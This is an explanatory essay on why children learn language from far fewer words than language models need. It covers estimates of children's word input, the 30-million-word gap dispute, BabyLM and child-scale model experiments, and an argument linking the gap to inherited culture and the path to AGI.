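# The data-efficiency gap between children and language models, and what it shows about inherited culture

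## The argument from the data gap to inherited culture

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn to do this from books, articles, Wikipedia and a large share of the public web. Children become fluent on a tiny fraction of that much language. Some writers infer from this difference that language models are weak learners that succeed because people have written so much down. From this they draw conclusions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do.

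### How a language model learns

Developers first cut text into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. The model's core task, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is to estimate how probable a given sequence of tokens is. The chain rule of probability splits that task into a series of predictions about the next token:

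P(the, cat, sat) = P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the, cat)

The upright bar means "given". A model that can estimate each factor on the right can also generate text by predicting a token, adding it to the text so far, and repeating the step on the longer text.

Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns a stretch of text into probabilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next in a passage, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Training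 lowers the average penalty over the whole body of text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that nobody has to label the text, because the order of the words supplies the right answer each time. This is why developers can use so much of it.

A learner is more data-efficient, or sample-efficient, the less data it needs to reach a given level of performance. The level must be stated because ten million words may be enough to learn where adjectives go but far too few to learn organic chemistry. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). By that definition, a learner that needs more data to reach the same level is less intelligent, whatever it can do once trained.

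### Individual learning, social learning and culture

A dinner fork illustrates four terms the argument relies on. If a toddler tries to pick up slippery pasta with a spoon and then a fork, and finds that the prongs hold it, she has learned individually, from her own observation and trial. If she watches her father spear the pasta and does the same, she has learned socially. The fork, the word "fork" and the table manners that go with it are inherited culture, because she received them from earlier generations. The fork is also a product of cumulative culture, which improves over time because each generation keeps what it received and adds to it. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, mention forks and paper clips as simple objects that went through a succession of inferior versions before one design prevailed.

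Biologists define social learning broadly enough to cover text. *Social behavior mediates the use of social and personal information*, a study of wild jays, defines it to include learning from another animal's products as well as from the animal itself. A book is a product of a person, so a model that learns from books is learning socially in this sense. It learns from the cultural record, the part of human culture that people have stored in text, images, code and recordings.

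In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) reduce cumulative culture to four conditions: someone changes a behaviour or an artefact, typically through individual learning; others acquire the change socially; the change improves performance; and the cycle repeats, so that improvements build up. Researchers call this build-up the ratchet effect, because a ratchet turns in only one direction. It requires both a source of new behaviours or artefacts and social learning, which keeps them from being lost when their inventors die.

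### The gap and its name

Children hear roughly ten million to a hundred million words in early development, while developers train many current language models on trillions (Feng and Frank, 2026, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*).

The term "data gap" goes back to the psychologist Michael Frank's *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), which estimated the gap at a factor of between a thousand and a hundred thousand. Frank offered three possible explanations, which can all be true at once. Children may start with evolved knowledge or constraints; they learn language alongside sight, touch and the other senses; and much of their language comes from conversations they take part in. He added that differences in testing might account for some of the apparent gap, since researchers often give models complex reasoning problems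 and give children simple tasks with plenty of support. His *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) proposed another possible explanation: children need fewer exposures to learn each new word as they grow, while the language models he trained showed no such acceleration.

The linguists Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) had already cited the data gap in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* as evidence against the claim that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. Their dispute was about theories of human language, while the argument about inherited culture is about machines and needs several more steps.

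### The argument in six premises

In the argument below, much of the case about data comes from Patel, and the link to culture comes from research on cultural evolution.

1. Children reach competence in a language on vastly fewer words than language models.
2. The competence that children and models reach is the same.
3. The difference lies in the learner. Model size, genetic inheritance, sensory experience and better-chosen language do not explain it.
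4. Models reach adult performance through the volume of the cultural record.
5. A learner of that kind cannot extend the record by itself.
6. This limit determines the path to AGI.

Premises 1 to 3 support the intermediate conclusion that language models are weak individual learners. The remaining steps lead from that conclusion to claims about culture and then about AGI.

### The comparison with children

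The word counts leave little doubt that models receive more language than children. How much they need is harder to establish, because training a model on ten trillion words does not show that one trillion would have been too few. A better test is to train models on about as many words as a child hears and measure how well they perform. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) cites evidence that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Models trained on 100 million words or fewer did not consistently perform at a human level on any syntactic benchmark in the analysis. This supports premise 1, although the models fell short by less than a thousandfold gap in data might suggest.

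It is easy to accept premise 2, that children and models acquire the same competence, without noticing. A five-year-old speaks fluently but cannot draft a contract, while a large model can do both. If most of the trillions of words in a model's training set go towards contracts, chemistry and programming, then comparing the whole set with the words a child hears overstates the gap in language learning itself. Results from small models suggest that the choice of competence matters. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of recordings of children aged 6 to 36 months. Their performance on grammar improved acceptably with more data, but their performance on meaning and world knowledge improved less than that of models trained on synthetic text. Frank expected a gap to remain even under fair tests, since human adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for language models despite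 having heard and read far less. His point is strong for any single test but weaker for the whole range of subjects that a large model covers, which no adult has mastered.

Premise 3 depends on ruling out rival explanations, and Patel has tried to rule out several. Some people object that evolution has already trained the human brain; he answers that the genome is too small to store the contents of a trained model. He doubts that the senses explain much, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He estimates the effect of model size with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. He concludes that even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed for the same result by only about a factor of ten.

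Even if each answer is right, the premise may still fail, because partial explanations multiply and no single one has to close the whole gap. If model size accounted for a factor of ten, sensory experience for another ten and better-chosen language for ten more, together they would account for a factor of a thousand, the lower end of Frank's estimate.

"The learner" is also ambiguous. Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings and learning goals for the brain. A child inherits these genetically, but they are also part of what makes the child a good learner. Premise 3 therefore depends on distinguishing a head start in knowledge from a better way of learning, because only a better way of learning supports it.

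Another difficulty is the inference that a learner who needs a great deal of data is a weak individual learner. The words a child hears come from other people, so a child acquiring a language is learning socially. Word counts most directly measure how efficiently each learner extracts a language from other people's speech and writing. Individual learning also plays a part, since adults do not explain the rules of grammar to a toddler, who has to work them out. But even if models extract patterns from text inefficiently, word counts may not show how well they would learn from their own trials.

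Patel's driving example bears on that doubt more directly. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting 16 years of physical experience, he estimates that the teenager has used a thousandth or less of the data Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving models. The example is about learning to act, which is closer to individual learning, though the systems are not language models.

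### What the cultural record contributes

Premise 4 has well-known defenders. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are best understood as a way to use information other people have accumulated. But the size of the training set is not enough to establish the premise. A model might need trillions of words because it needs many repetitions of the same grammar and common sense, or because it is learning many different facts and skills. Only in the second case would the breadth of human culture compensate for what the model lacks.

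Patel finds signs of the same dependence after the initial training on text. He says each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. They do this for narrow tasks such as converting old documents into polished Word files. He points out that someone who is already educated does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

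People also depend on inherited culture, as models do. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that no individual is clever enough to work out alone what even the simplest foraging society knows. One of their cases is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which set out in 1845 with two ships, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in the heart of Netsilik territory. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, have lived there for almost a thousand years, and the island's main harbour has a name that means "lots of fat". Franklin's men had two years to work out how to live there, but all of them died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he survived.

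A people can also lose local knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows but could not recreate them. They went without these tools for about forty years, until visitors from Baffin Island reintroduced them.

People and models both depend on inherited culture, so the comparison between them is about how much of it each learner has to take in and what each can add to it. Amundsen, for example, needed two winters and some willing teachers to learn what he did.

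### Whether a weak learner can exceed the record

Premise 5 is the most vulnerable part of the argument. Models could be weak individual learners and still exceed the record, because strong individual learners are not the only source of improvement. Richerson and Boyd argue that a population of people with relatively weak individual intelligence, inventing and selecting ideas over many generations, can produce adaptations far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent.

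Mesoudi and Thornton review a modest demonstration in pigeons, an experiment by Sasaki and Biro. One bird learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with a naive partner. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird in each pair with a new naive one, over five "generations". By the end, these chains flew shorter routes than lone birds or fixed pairs that kept flying the same route. The review also describes a mathematical model by Joseph Henrich in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation, and skill rises through occasional lucky guesses or errors. In that model, populations that are too small cannot sustain complex skills, because copying errors degrade them.

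A learner that needs a million attempts for each success can still go beyond the record if each attempt takes few resources and some check reliably identifies the successes. Patel describes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, in similar terms: the model generates hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, a checking program finds the good ones, and further training makes such answers more likely. He says this works only if the model gives the correct solution some probability to begin with.

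Individuals still need some problem-solving ability for culture to accumulate. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, ran a computer-based experiment in which people and simulated learners built virtual artefacts. Groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, but human reasoning was important to the innovations. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* cites findings that cumulative culture emerges only above certain thresholds of individual problem-solving ability.

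Premise 5 can therefore still be true in two ways. Language models might fall below the threshold, which experiments could test. Or "by itself" might mean without populations, tools and outside checks, but then the premise is close to true of a lone human too. Farrell and colleagues judged in 2025 that artificial systems were very far from human capacities for building and revising models of the world, but saw no reason in principle why such a system could not acquire them.

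### The step to AGI

Even a real limit on what models can add would not settle premise 6. Patel regards the gap as very large, but he does not think it makes language models unimportant. Preparing a model for common office tasks takes a lot of data, but developers can then use that model in billions of sessions. He expects models to have more trouble with jobs that present unfamiliar problems every day, including software engineering. He says AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency, but he leaves open whether inefficient learners can do that research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that data shortages would slow a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement of AI but would not prevent it.

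## How many words children hear and models read

Premise 1 compares two word counts. Developers know how much text they train their models on, whether or not they publish the figure. Nobody has a complete record of what a child hears from birth to adulthood, so researchers record a few hours or days and multiply. The totals below leave out everything a child sees, hears and touches other than words.

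### Measuring what a child hears

The older method is to visit a family at home, record for an hour or less and transcribe the tape. The psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley used this method for a 1995 book. They recorded 42 families for an hour a month each, then spent four years transcribing and analysing more than 1,300 hours of tape.

In the newer method, the child wears a small recorder in a chest pocket all day. Software called LENA (Language Environment Analysis) picks out the adult speech and estimates the number of words from the pattern of consonants and vowels. When its developers checked it against 70 hours of human transcripts, its counts were on average 2% too low. LENA cannot distinguish adults' speech to the child from their speech to others in the room, and its adult word count excludes speech from television and other children.

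When researchers recorded 44 infants in both hour-long videos and day-long audio, the videos contained two to four times as many nouns per minute. Parents may talk more when they know a camera is running, and a short session can miss the quiet parts of a day. Totals extrapolated from short recordings are therefore likely to be too high.

One large set of LENA recordings covers 329 English-speaking families around Denver, with children aged 2 to 48 months. After the first few months, adults spoke an average of about 12,600 words within the children's hearing in a twelve-hour day, and this average stayed roughly level as the children grew. That comes to about 4.6 million words a year, or 23 million by a child's fifth birthday. But families differ widely. In another set of recordings, of children aged two to four, the daily count ranged from about 3,200 to about 45,500 words.

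Frank allows for this variation with rough upper and lower bounds. At the upper bound, a child receives about a million words a month, or 60 million by age 5 and about 200 million by age 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, takes in at least another ten million words a year, and Frank puts the total for a keen reader of 20 at about 400 million. At the lower bound, a child receives about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age 5 and, in Frank's rounding, 30 million by age 20 without any reading.

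Researchers who train small models often use 100 million words as the human figure. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) gives this as the number of words a 13-year-old may have encountered and credits it to the Denver recordings, which stop at age four. If the Denver average held until 13, the total would be about 60 million. Evenings, school and reading could plausibly supply the rest, but the 100 million figure is an extrapolation from toddlers to teenagers.

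### The dispute over 30 million words

Hart and Risley's study is best known for comparing rich and poor families. According to *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior*, they estimated that children in families on welfare heard about 8,600 words a day, working-class children about 17,500, and children of professional parents more than 30,000. Over four years, the lowest rate gives about 13 million words and the highest about 44 million. This difference became famous as the "30 million word gap". The estimate for families on welfare is based on only six of the 42 families.

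Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2019), in *Reexamining the Verbal Environments of Children From Different Socioeconomic Backgrounds*, tested the claim with home observations of 42 children in five American communities. They separately counted words spoken to the child by the main caregivers, words spoken to the child by the whole family, and all words spoken within the child's hearing. Even on the first count, which is closest to what Hart and Risley measured, caregivers in a low-income African American community in the Black Belt, a region of the American South, directed 1,838 words an hour to their children. Hart and Risley had found 616 in their welfare group, whose families were also African American, and 2,153 in their professional group. With the two wider counts, the gap disappeared.

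Golinkoff, Hoff and colleagues, in *Language Matters*, rejected this conclusion because the new study had no group of highly educated parents comparable to Hart and Risley's professionals, so it could not repeat their main comparison. They also objected to counting overheard speech. To learn from other people's conversation, a toddler has to stop what she is doing, follow an exchange that does not involve her and guess what the speakers are talking about. Golinkoff and colleagues knew of no evidence that children learn this way when first acquiring language.

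Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2018) conceded in their reply, *Language Does Matter*, that they lacked a professional group and had not measured the children's language outcomes. They maintained that income alone cannot predict how much caregivers talk to children, since the amount differed threefold between two low-income African American samples.

Later studies still find differences between groups, but they have made the headline number look less certain. In the Denver recordings, children of less educated mothers heard fewer adult words on average, with wide variation within each group. *The education word gap emerges by 18 months*, a study of Australian families that also used LENA, found a gap linked to parents' education. According to Oates (2020), David Purpura of Purdue University has since called for more precise measurements of children's language environments.

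The dispute matters a lot for schools and social policy, but much less for the comparison with language models. Children in Hart and Risley's professional group heard about three and a half times as many words as those in the welfare group. That difference is small beside the gap between children and language models, which is a factor of many thousands. Golinkoff and colleagues themselves say that virtually all children learn to take part in everyday conversation.

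### Children whom adults rarely address

Both sides of that dispute studied American homes, where adults talk to small children a lot by world standards. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* cites observations that the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of lowland Bolivia, spoke to young children, and especially infants, for only about one minute an hour. Assuming 150 words a minute and a twelve-hour day, that is about 660,000 words a year, or 3.3 million by age five. The total is probably too low, since people may talk more to children as they get older.

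These children overhear far more speech than people direct at them. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* found that Shipibo-Konibo children in the Peruvian Amazon heard 3.9 minutes an hour of speech directed at them, almost half of it from other children, and 16.3 minutes of surrounding speech. It also cites figures for the Tseltal Maya of southern Mexico (3.6 minutes directed and 21 surrounding) and for speakers of Yélî Dnye in Papua New Guinea (3.1 and 35.9). The paper cautions against close comparison between the studies.

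The total therefore depends heavily on whether overheard speech counts as input. More recently, *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* used gaze to test whether 21 Tseltal infants, with an average age of 11 months, recognised common nouns. Their mothers carry them on their backs for most of the day. None of the infants could walk yet, and Tseltal children seem to start receiving much more speech directed at them when they begin walking. The infants may have learned words from conversations around them, contrary to what Golinkoff and colleagues would expect, or they may have needed only a few minutes of direct speech an hour.

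Either explanation supports premise 1. A child who becomes fluent on little input is a better test of data efficiency than one from a talkative household, who may hear many more words than fluency requires.

### What models read

According to Frank, GPT-3 was trained on about half a trillion tokens, and Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, on about one trillion. Trhlik and colleagues put the figure for Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, at about 15 trillion. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Patel estimates that the most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

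The training set grew thirtyfold from GPT-3 to Llama 3, while the number of words children hear stayed the same, so the data gap widened by the same factor. It widened because developers found that more data made models more capable and could afford to use it, not because models had become thirty times worse at learning. GPT-3 already wrote fluent English, so a comparison based on Llama 3 overstates how much text a model needs for fluency alone.

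### Working out the ratio

Children's input is measured in words and models' input in tokens, so comparing them requires a conversion. At three quarters of a word per token, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words. Frank's upper bound for a five-year-old is 60 million words, which makes the ratio about 190,000 to one. The table repeats the calculation for other ages and estimates.

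| Child or young person | Words received | Words in Llama 3's training data for each word received |
|---|---|---|
| Age 5, Frank's lower bound | 6 million | 1,900,000 |
| Age 5, Denver average | 23 million | 490,000 |
| Age 5, Frank's upper bound | 60 million | 190,000 |
| Age 13, Trhlik and colleagues | 100 million | 110,000 |
| Age 20, Frank's lower bound | 30 million | 380,000 |
| Age 20, Frank's upper bound with reading | 400 million | 28,000 |

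The ratio varies almost seventyfold with age and household. It is smallest for older readers, who are also the fairest comparison for a model that learned from books and websites. But even a 20-year-old who has read two or three books a week for years has encountered only about one word for every 28,000 in Llama 3's training data. The word-count part of premise 1 therefore holds at every age and for every estimate in the table.

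Published summaries of the gap do not always match the figures behind them. Trhlik and colleagues say that children encounter three to four orders of magnitude less language than conventional models, a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Their example compares 15 trillion tokens with 100 million words, which gives a factor of 150,000, or about 110,000 after converting the tokens to words.

Patel, by contrast, overstates the gap, at least for most of the range he gives. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. He compares this with "10s to 100s of trillions of tokens" for models and calls the difference "close to a million fold". Ten trillion tokens would give a ratio of 50,000, and a hundred trillion would give 500,000. Converting tokens to words lowers these ratios to about 38,000 and 380,000. A model would need about 270 trillion tokens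 to reach a million, which is possible only towards the top of his range. However, his figure for people may be too high, which would make the true ratio larger. The Denver recordings average about 1,050 adult words an hour, although they do not include reading.

The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' press release *Brains over Bots* (2025) states that a human learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. The release shows no calculation, and a note at the end says that the institute's staff used AI models to help create the release. It announces Rowland, Westermann and colleagues' *Constructing language* (2026), which proposes a framework for explaining how children build up a language from what they hear. The paper's abstract does not mention the 92,000-year figure.

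The figure of 92,000 years is at least plausible as a measure of listening time. At the Denver rate of 4.6 million words a year, a child would hear about 420 billion words in that time, or 560 billion tokens, which is close to the size of GPT-3's training set. The same calculation for Llama 3 gives about 2.4 million years. Both figures measure only how long a child would have to listen to hear as many words as the model read. They don't measure how long it takes to learn a language, which children do in a few years.

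### Overheard speech and repeated reading

LENA counts every adult word within range, so the Denver average includes overheard speech. If only speech directed at the child counts, as Golinkoff and colleagues would argue for the earliest stage of learning, the child's total shrinks. The ratio would then grow at least fourfold for children like those in the Shipibo-Konibo recordings, and at least elevenfold for children like those in the Yélî Dnye recordings.

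A model's word count also depends on whether repeated text is counted. Developers can train a model on the same text many times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Trhlik and colleagues describe a model that trained on the 100-million-word collection for 1,500 epochs. The collection contains as much language as the 13-year-old in their comparison received, but with repetition the model processed about 150 billion words. Its training took roughly as much computing time as that of BERT, an earlier and much larger-scale language model trained on about three billion tokens of text.

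Counts of children's input include repetition. If a father reads the same bedtime story on fifty nights, its words count fifty times. A comparable count for the model includes every epoch, which gives it 1,500 times as many words as the 13-year-old. Counting only distinct text measures how much language someone has to collect to train a model.

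## What models learn from a child's quantity of words

The ratios in the last section depend on the assumption that children and models reach the same competence (premise 2). Researchers test this by training models on about as many words as a child hears, then measuring grammar, word meaning, world knowledge and reasoning separately.

### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as the rule that an English verb agrees with its subject. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires factual knowledge, reasoning and an understanding of other people. The sentence "She put the ice cream in the oven to keep it cold" breaks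 no rule of English, but a reader has to know that ovens heat food to see what is wrong with it.

Researchers usually test formal competence with minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences of which only one is acceptable:

- The dogs near the gate are barking.
- The dogs near the gate is barking.

The tester calculates the probability the model gives each whole sentence, and the model passes if the first is more probable. Guessing would score 50%. A model that has only learned which words tend to be neighbours will probably fail, because the singular noun "gate" comes just before the verb. The same method can test functional competence if both sentences are grammatical but only one is plausible.

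*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021), by Yian Zhang, Alex Warstadt and colleagues, gave an early sign that the two kinds of competence need different amounts of text. It compared models trained on one million, 10 million, 100 million and a billion words. The models needed between 10 and 100 million words to learn most of the grammatical and semantic features tested, but far more to learn common-sense knowledge and the other skills that typical language-understanding tasks require. The training text came from Wikipedia and self-published books, so the experiment matched the amount of language a child hears but not its content.

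### The BabyLM competition

In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, teams build the best language model they can from at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. They can use the organisers' collection, which mixes speech to children with children's stories, film subtitles, adult conversation and simple Wikipedia articles, or supply their own text. Since 2025 the leaderboard has accepted only models trained on about ten passes or fewer through their text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for this limit. Models trained with more computation tended to score higher in 2024, and a child would not plausibly hear every sentence hundreds of times.

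The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, combines two ways of training. A GPT-type model predicts each token from the ones before it. A BERT-type model receives a sentence with some tokens hidden and predicts them from the words on both sides. To predict "gate" in "The dogs near the gate are barking", a GPT-type model can use only "The dogs near the", while a BERT-type model can also use "are barking".

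GPT-type and BERT-type models normally make their predictions at different positions in the sequence. GPT-BERT shifts the prediction of a hidden token back by one position, to where a GPT-type model would make it, so that a single network can train on both tasks. The best entries of 2025 kept this design but hid easy tokens less often, which concentrates training on the hard ones. These were Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser's model in the 10-million-word track and Kosmopoulou and colleagues' model in the 100-million-word track.

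Many other teams tried to imitate childhood more directly by presenting simple sentences first. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, ordering the text by hand this way has not consistently improved the models. Orderings based on the model's own progress have had larger effects, though they may have little to do with how children learn.

Two further tracks let entrants supply some of what text alone leaves out. In the interaction track, a second model could write text for the learner or give it feedback, much as a parent might. In the multimodal track, entrants could pair text with images. Choshen and colleagues report that no interaction entry beat the entries in the Strict track, and that no multimodal entry beat the organisers' own baseline models. For 2026 they merged both tracks into the main ones, partly because few teams had entered. There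 were too few entries to conclude that conversation and sight are useless to a learner, and captioned pictures are a poor substitute for what a toddler sees while someone is talking to her.

The organisers also say that in-context learning is hard to obtain in models of this size. In-context learning is when a trained model uses examples or instructions in its input without any change to its parameters. For example, a large model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, will usually translate the fourth. The difficulty of obtaining this ability in small models matters for premise 2 because in-context learning is a way of learning rather than a body of facts. If it appears only with much more text, then the extra trillions of words give a model more than general knowledge.

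### Small models beside larger ones

The retrospective analysis found that BabyLM models generally fall short of people on grammar. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, Song, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared competition entries with two published models trained on far more text, Qwen3-0.6B and BERT-base-Chinese. Entrants could use only 102 million words of text but could train on it as many times as they liked. The language-understanding score in the table averages eight tasks, including minimal pairs, reading comprehension and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The character score averages four sets of minimal pairs about how Chinese characters sound and which parts they contain.

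| Model | Training text | Language understanding | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' small BERT | 102 million words | 57.7 | 51.9 |
| Best entry on language understanding | up to 102 million words | 61.0 | 55.7 |
| Overall winner, BabyDragon | 93 million words | 60.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | large collection | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| BERT-base-Chinese | large collection | 66.0 | 57.1 |

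On language understanding, the best small-data entry beat one of the larger-data models and came five points behind the other. Both larger-data models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the result is a poor guide to how a leading model would do. Most of the tasks also involved extra training on labelled examples before the test, so the scores reflect that training as well as what the models learned from plain text.

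BabyDragon's training text included 6.8 million added words of explicit statements about pronunciation and character structure, along with grammar examples generated by rule. With these additions, a model trained on 93 million words beat Qwen3-0.6B by 30 points on characters. It did well on pairs of homophones that the added statements didn't include, but its knowledge of a character's parts depended much more on whether the statements had covered that character. A small amount of text can therefore teach a narrow subject if the text is about that subject. Large collections cover thousands of subjects, most of them thinly, so a lot of ordinary text is needed before any particular fact comes up often enough for the model to learn it.

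### What is in a family's conversation

BabyLM's text contains a good deal that no toddler hears. *Baby Scale* used only transcripts from head cameras worn by young children in 20 English-speaking families. The researchers trained one model on each family's transcripts, others on transcripts from a mixture of families, and one on all 20 families together. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results. They removed every test item containing a token that never occurred in the transcripts, so unfamiliar words cannot explain the models' failures.

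The table gives the results for GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. The property test requires simple reasoning, such as inferring that an invented kind of bird has the properties of birds. Random guessing would score 50% on the tests of grammar, properties and world knowledge. The figure for word meaning is the correlation between the model's and people's judgements of how similar two words are, where zero means no relation and one means perfect agreement.

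| Training data | Tokens | Grammar | Word meaning | Properties | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average | 142,000 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest single family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

Grammar scores improved clearly, word-meaning scores improved a little, and the other two stayed at chance. This result matches the split that Zhang and colleagues found, but at a much smaller scale and with real family conversation.

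But 2.8 million tokens is only about half a year of speech at the Denver average, so the experiment does not show what a model would learn from a whole childhood of speech. The researchers also trained models on 10 to 200 million tokens of conversations between children and adults that GPT-4 had invented. Scores then rose on all four tests, including the test of world knowledge. This suggests that a model can learn something about the world from as many words as a child hears. But GPT-4 had learned from an enormous collection of text, and its dialogues may contain more variety and information than family talk does.

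A small gap in grammar accuracy can reflect a large gap in data. Twenty times as much text raised the score by 12 points, or about nine points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a model nine points below human level would need ten times as much text to catch up, and probably more, since scores tend to rise more slowly near the top of a test.

### Learning words from sound

Every model discussed so far received its language as written text, already divided into words or parts of words. An infant hears a continuous stream of sound and has to discover where one word ends and the next begins. Researchers at Princeton have tried to model this earlier step with unusually complete records. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes how they recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days.

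Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, trained a separate model for each of eight of these children, whose transcripts ranged from 6 to 27 million words. *Science* has since published the study, according to Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*. Raviv and colleagues transcribed the home recordings and trained the models on a computer reading of the transcripts in eight clear female voices, one of them matched to the child's mother. This removed background noise, overlapping speakers and the natural melody of the original speech.

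The first part of each model sorted each fiftieth of a second of sound into one of 512 types, and the second part learned to predict which type came next. Each model trained on its child's days in order and, at the end of each day, trained again on samples of earlier speech, drawn more often from recent days. The models learned to distinguish 36 to 38 of the 39 English speech sounds that the researchers counted. They also learned thousands of words, and their progress on a standard list of 649 early words was within 22 days of the children's on average.

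Part of that match comes from how the researchers set up the models. They chose how often each model updated its parameters based on when the child understood 50 words. They timed the start of effective word learning by the age at which the child knew about half the list, and chose the amount of repetition that best aligned the two curves. The parents' reports of which words the children understood ended at 16 months, so the later part of each child's curve is an extrapolation. The models only partly matched the differences between children in how steeply vocabulary grew, which was a stricter test.

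The models also needed a great deal of speech. One child, whom the researchers call Coral, was surrounded by about 10 million words a year, more than twice the Denver average. When her model received half of each day's speech, which is close to that average, it learned only 19% as many words by 24 months as it did with all of it. With a tenth, slightly less than an hour a day, it learned none of the words on the list. Different settings might have helped the model learn more from less speech. But children in ordinary households learn to talk, so the result points to a real difference in data efficiency even for the sounds of words.

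That difference is larger when repetition is counted. The model learned words poorly with one to five passes over each day's quantity of speech and needed about 25 to 30. That much repetition would not have been allowed under BabyLM's limit of ten passes.

The models also learned less than what a parent means by knowing a word. Raviv and colleagues counted a word as learned when the model had confidently predicted its sounds in at least 15 places. The model had no objects to attach the word to, and the study did not address grammar. Linking words to objects takes another kind of input, such as video. MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI how kids* (2024) describes a model that learned to match words to objects from 61 hours of one child's head-camera footage.

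### How much a speaker has to store

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (2019), Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated how much information each part of a language takes up. They measured it in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits can pick out one possibility from about a thousand. Their best guess for an adult speaker of English is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, which is less than many digital photographs take up.

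Word meanings account for about 12 million of those bits, or 300 for each of 40,000 words. Mollica and Piantadosi got this figure by treating a meaning as a region in a space of possible meanings and estimating how many bits it takes to pick out that region. The sounds of the words take about 400,000 bits, their frequencies about 80,000, and grammar fewer than a thousand. The figure for meanings is very uncertain, ranging from about half a million bits to 40 million, but even the lowest estimate is hundreds of times the figure for grammar.

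This fits the experiments with small models, which learn grammar long before they learn much about meaning. It also shows the limited scope of the Princeton models, since the sounds of words make up only about 3% of the total.

However, the size of what a learner stores does not determine how much data the learner needs to find it. The code for a safe with a million combinations takes only 20 bits to write down, but someone without the code may have to try hundreds of thousands. Linguists who think children are born with constraints on grammar can accept that grammar takes little information to store and still argue that it is hard to discover from speech alone.

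The estimate also leaves out facts about the world, although these are hard to separate from word meanings. Someone who knows what "fridge" means knows that fridges keep food cold. The ice cream sentence therefore tests both, and a child can learn what it requires from being in a kitchen as well as from language.

### Objections to the comparison with children

The retrospective analysis questions whether success in BabyLM shows anything about how children learn. One concern is how little of the training text is speech to children. It made up only about 10% of the mixture for GPT-BERT's winning entry, which drew equally on BabyLM's collection, educational web pages, and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories. The winner of the 10-million-word track in 2025 used no speech to children. Cosmopedia is also a problem for any claim about data efficiency, because the model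 that wrote it had learned from far more than 100 million words.

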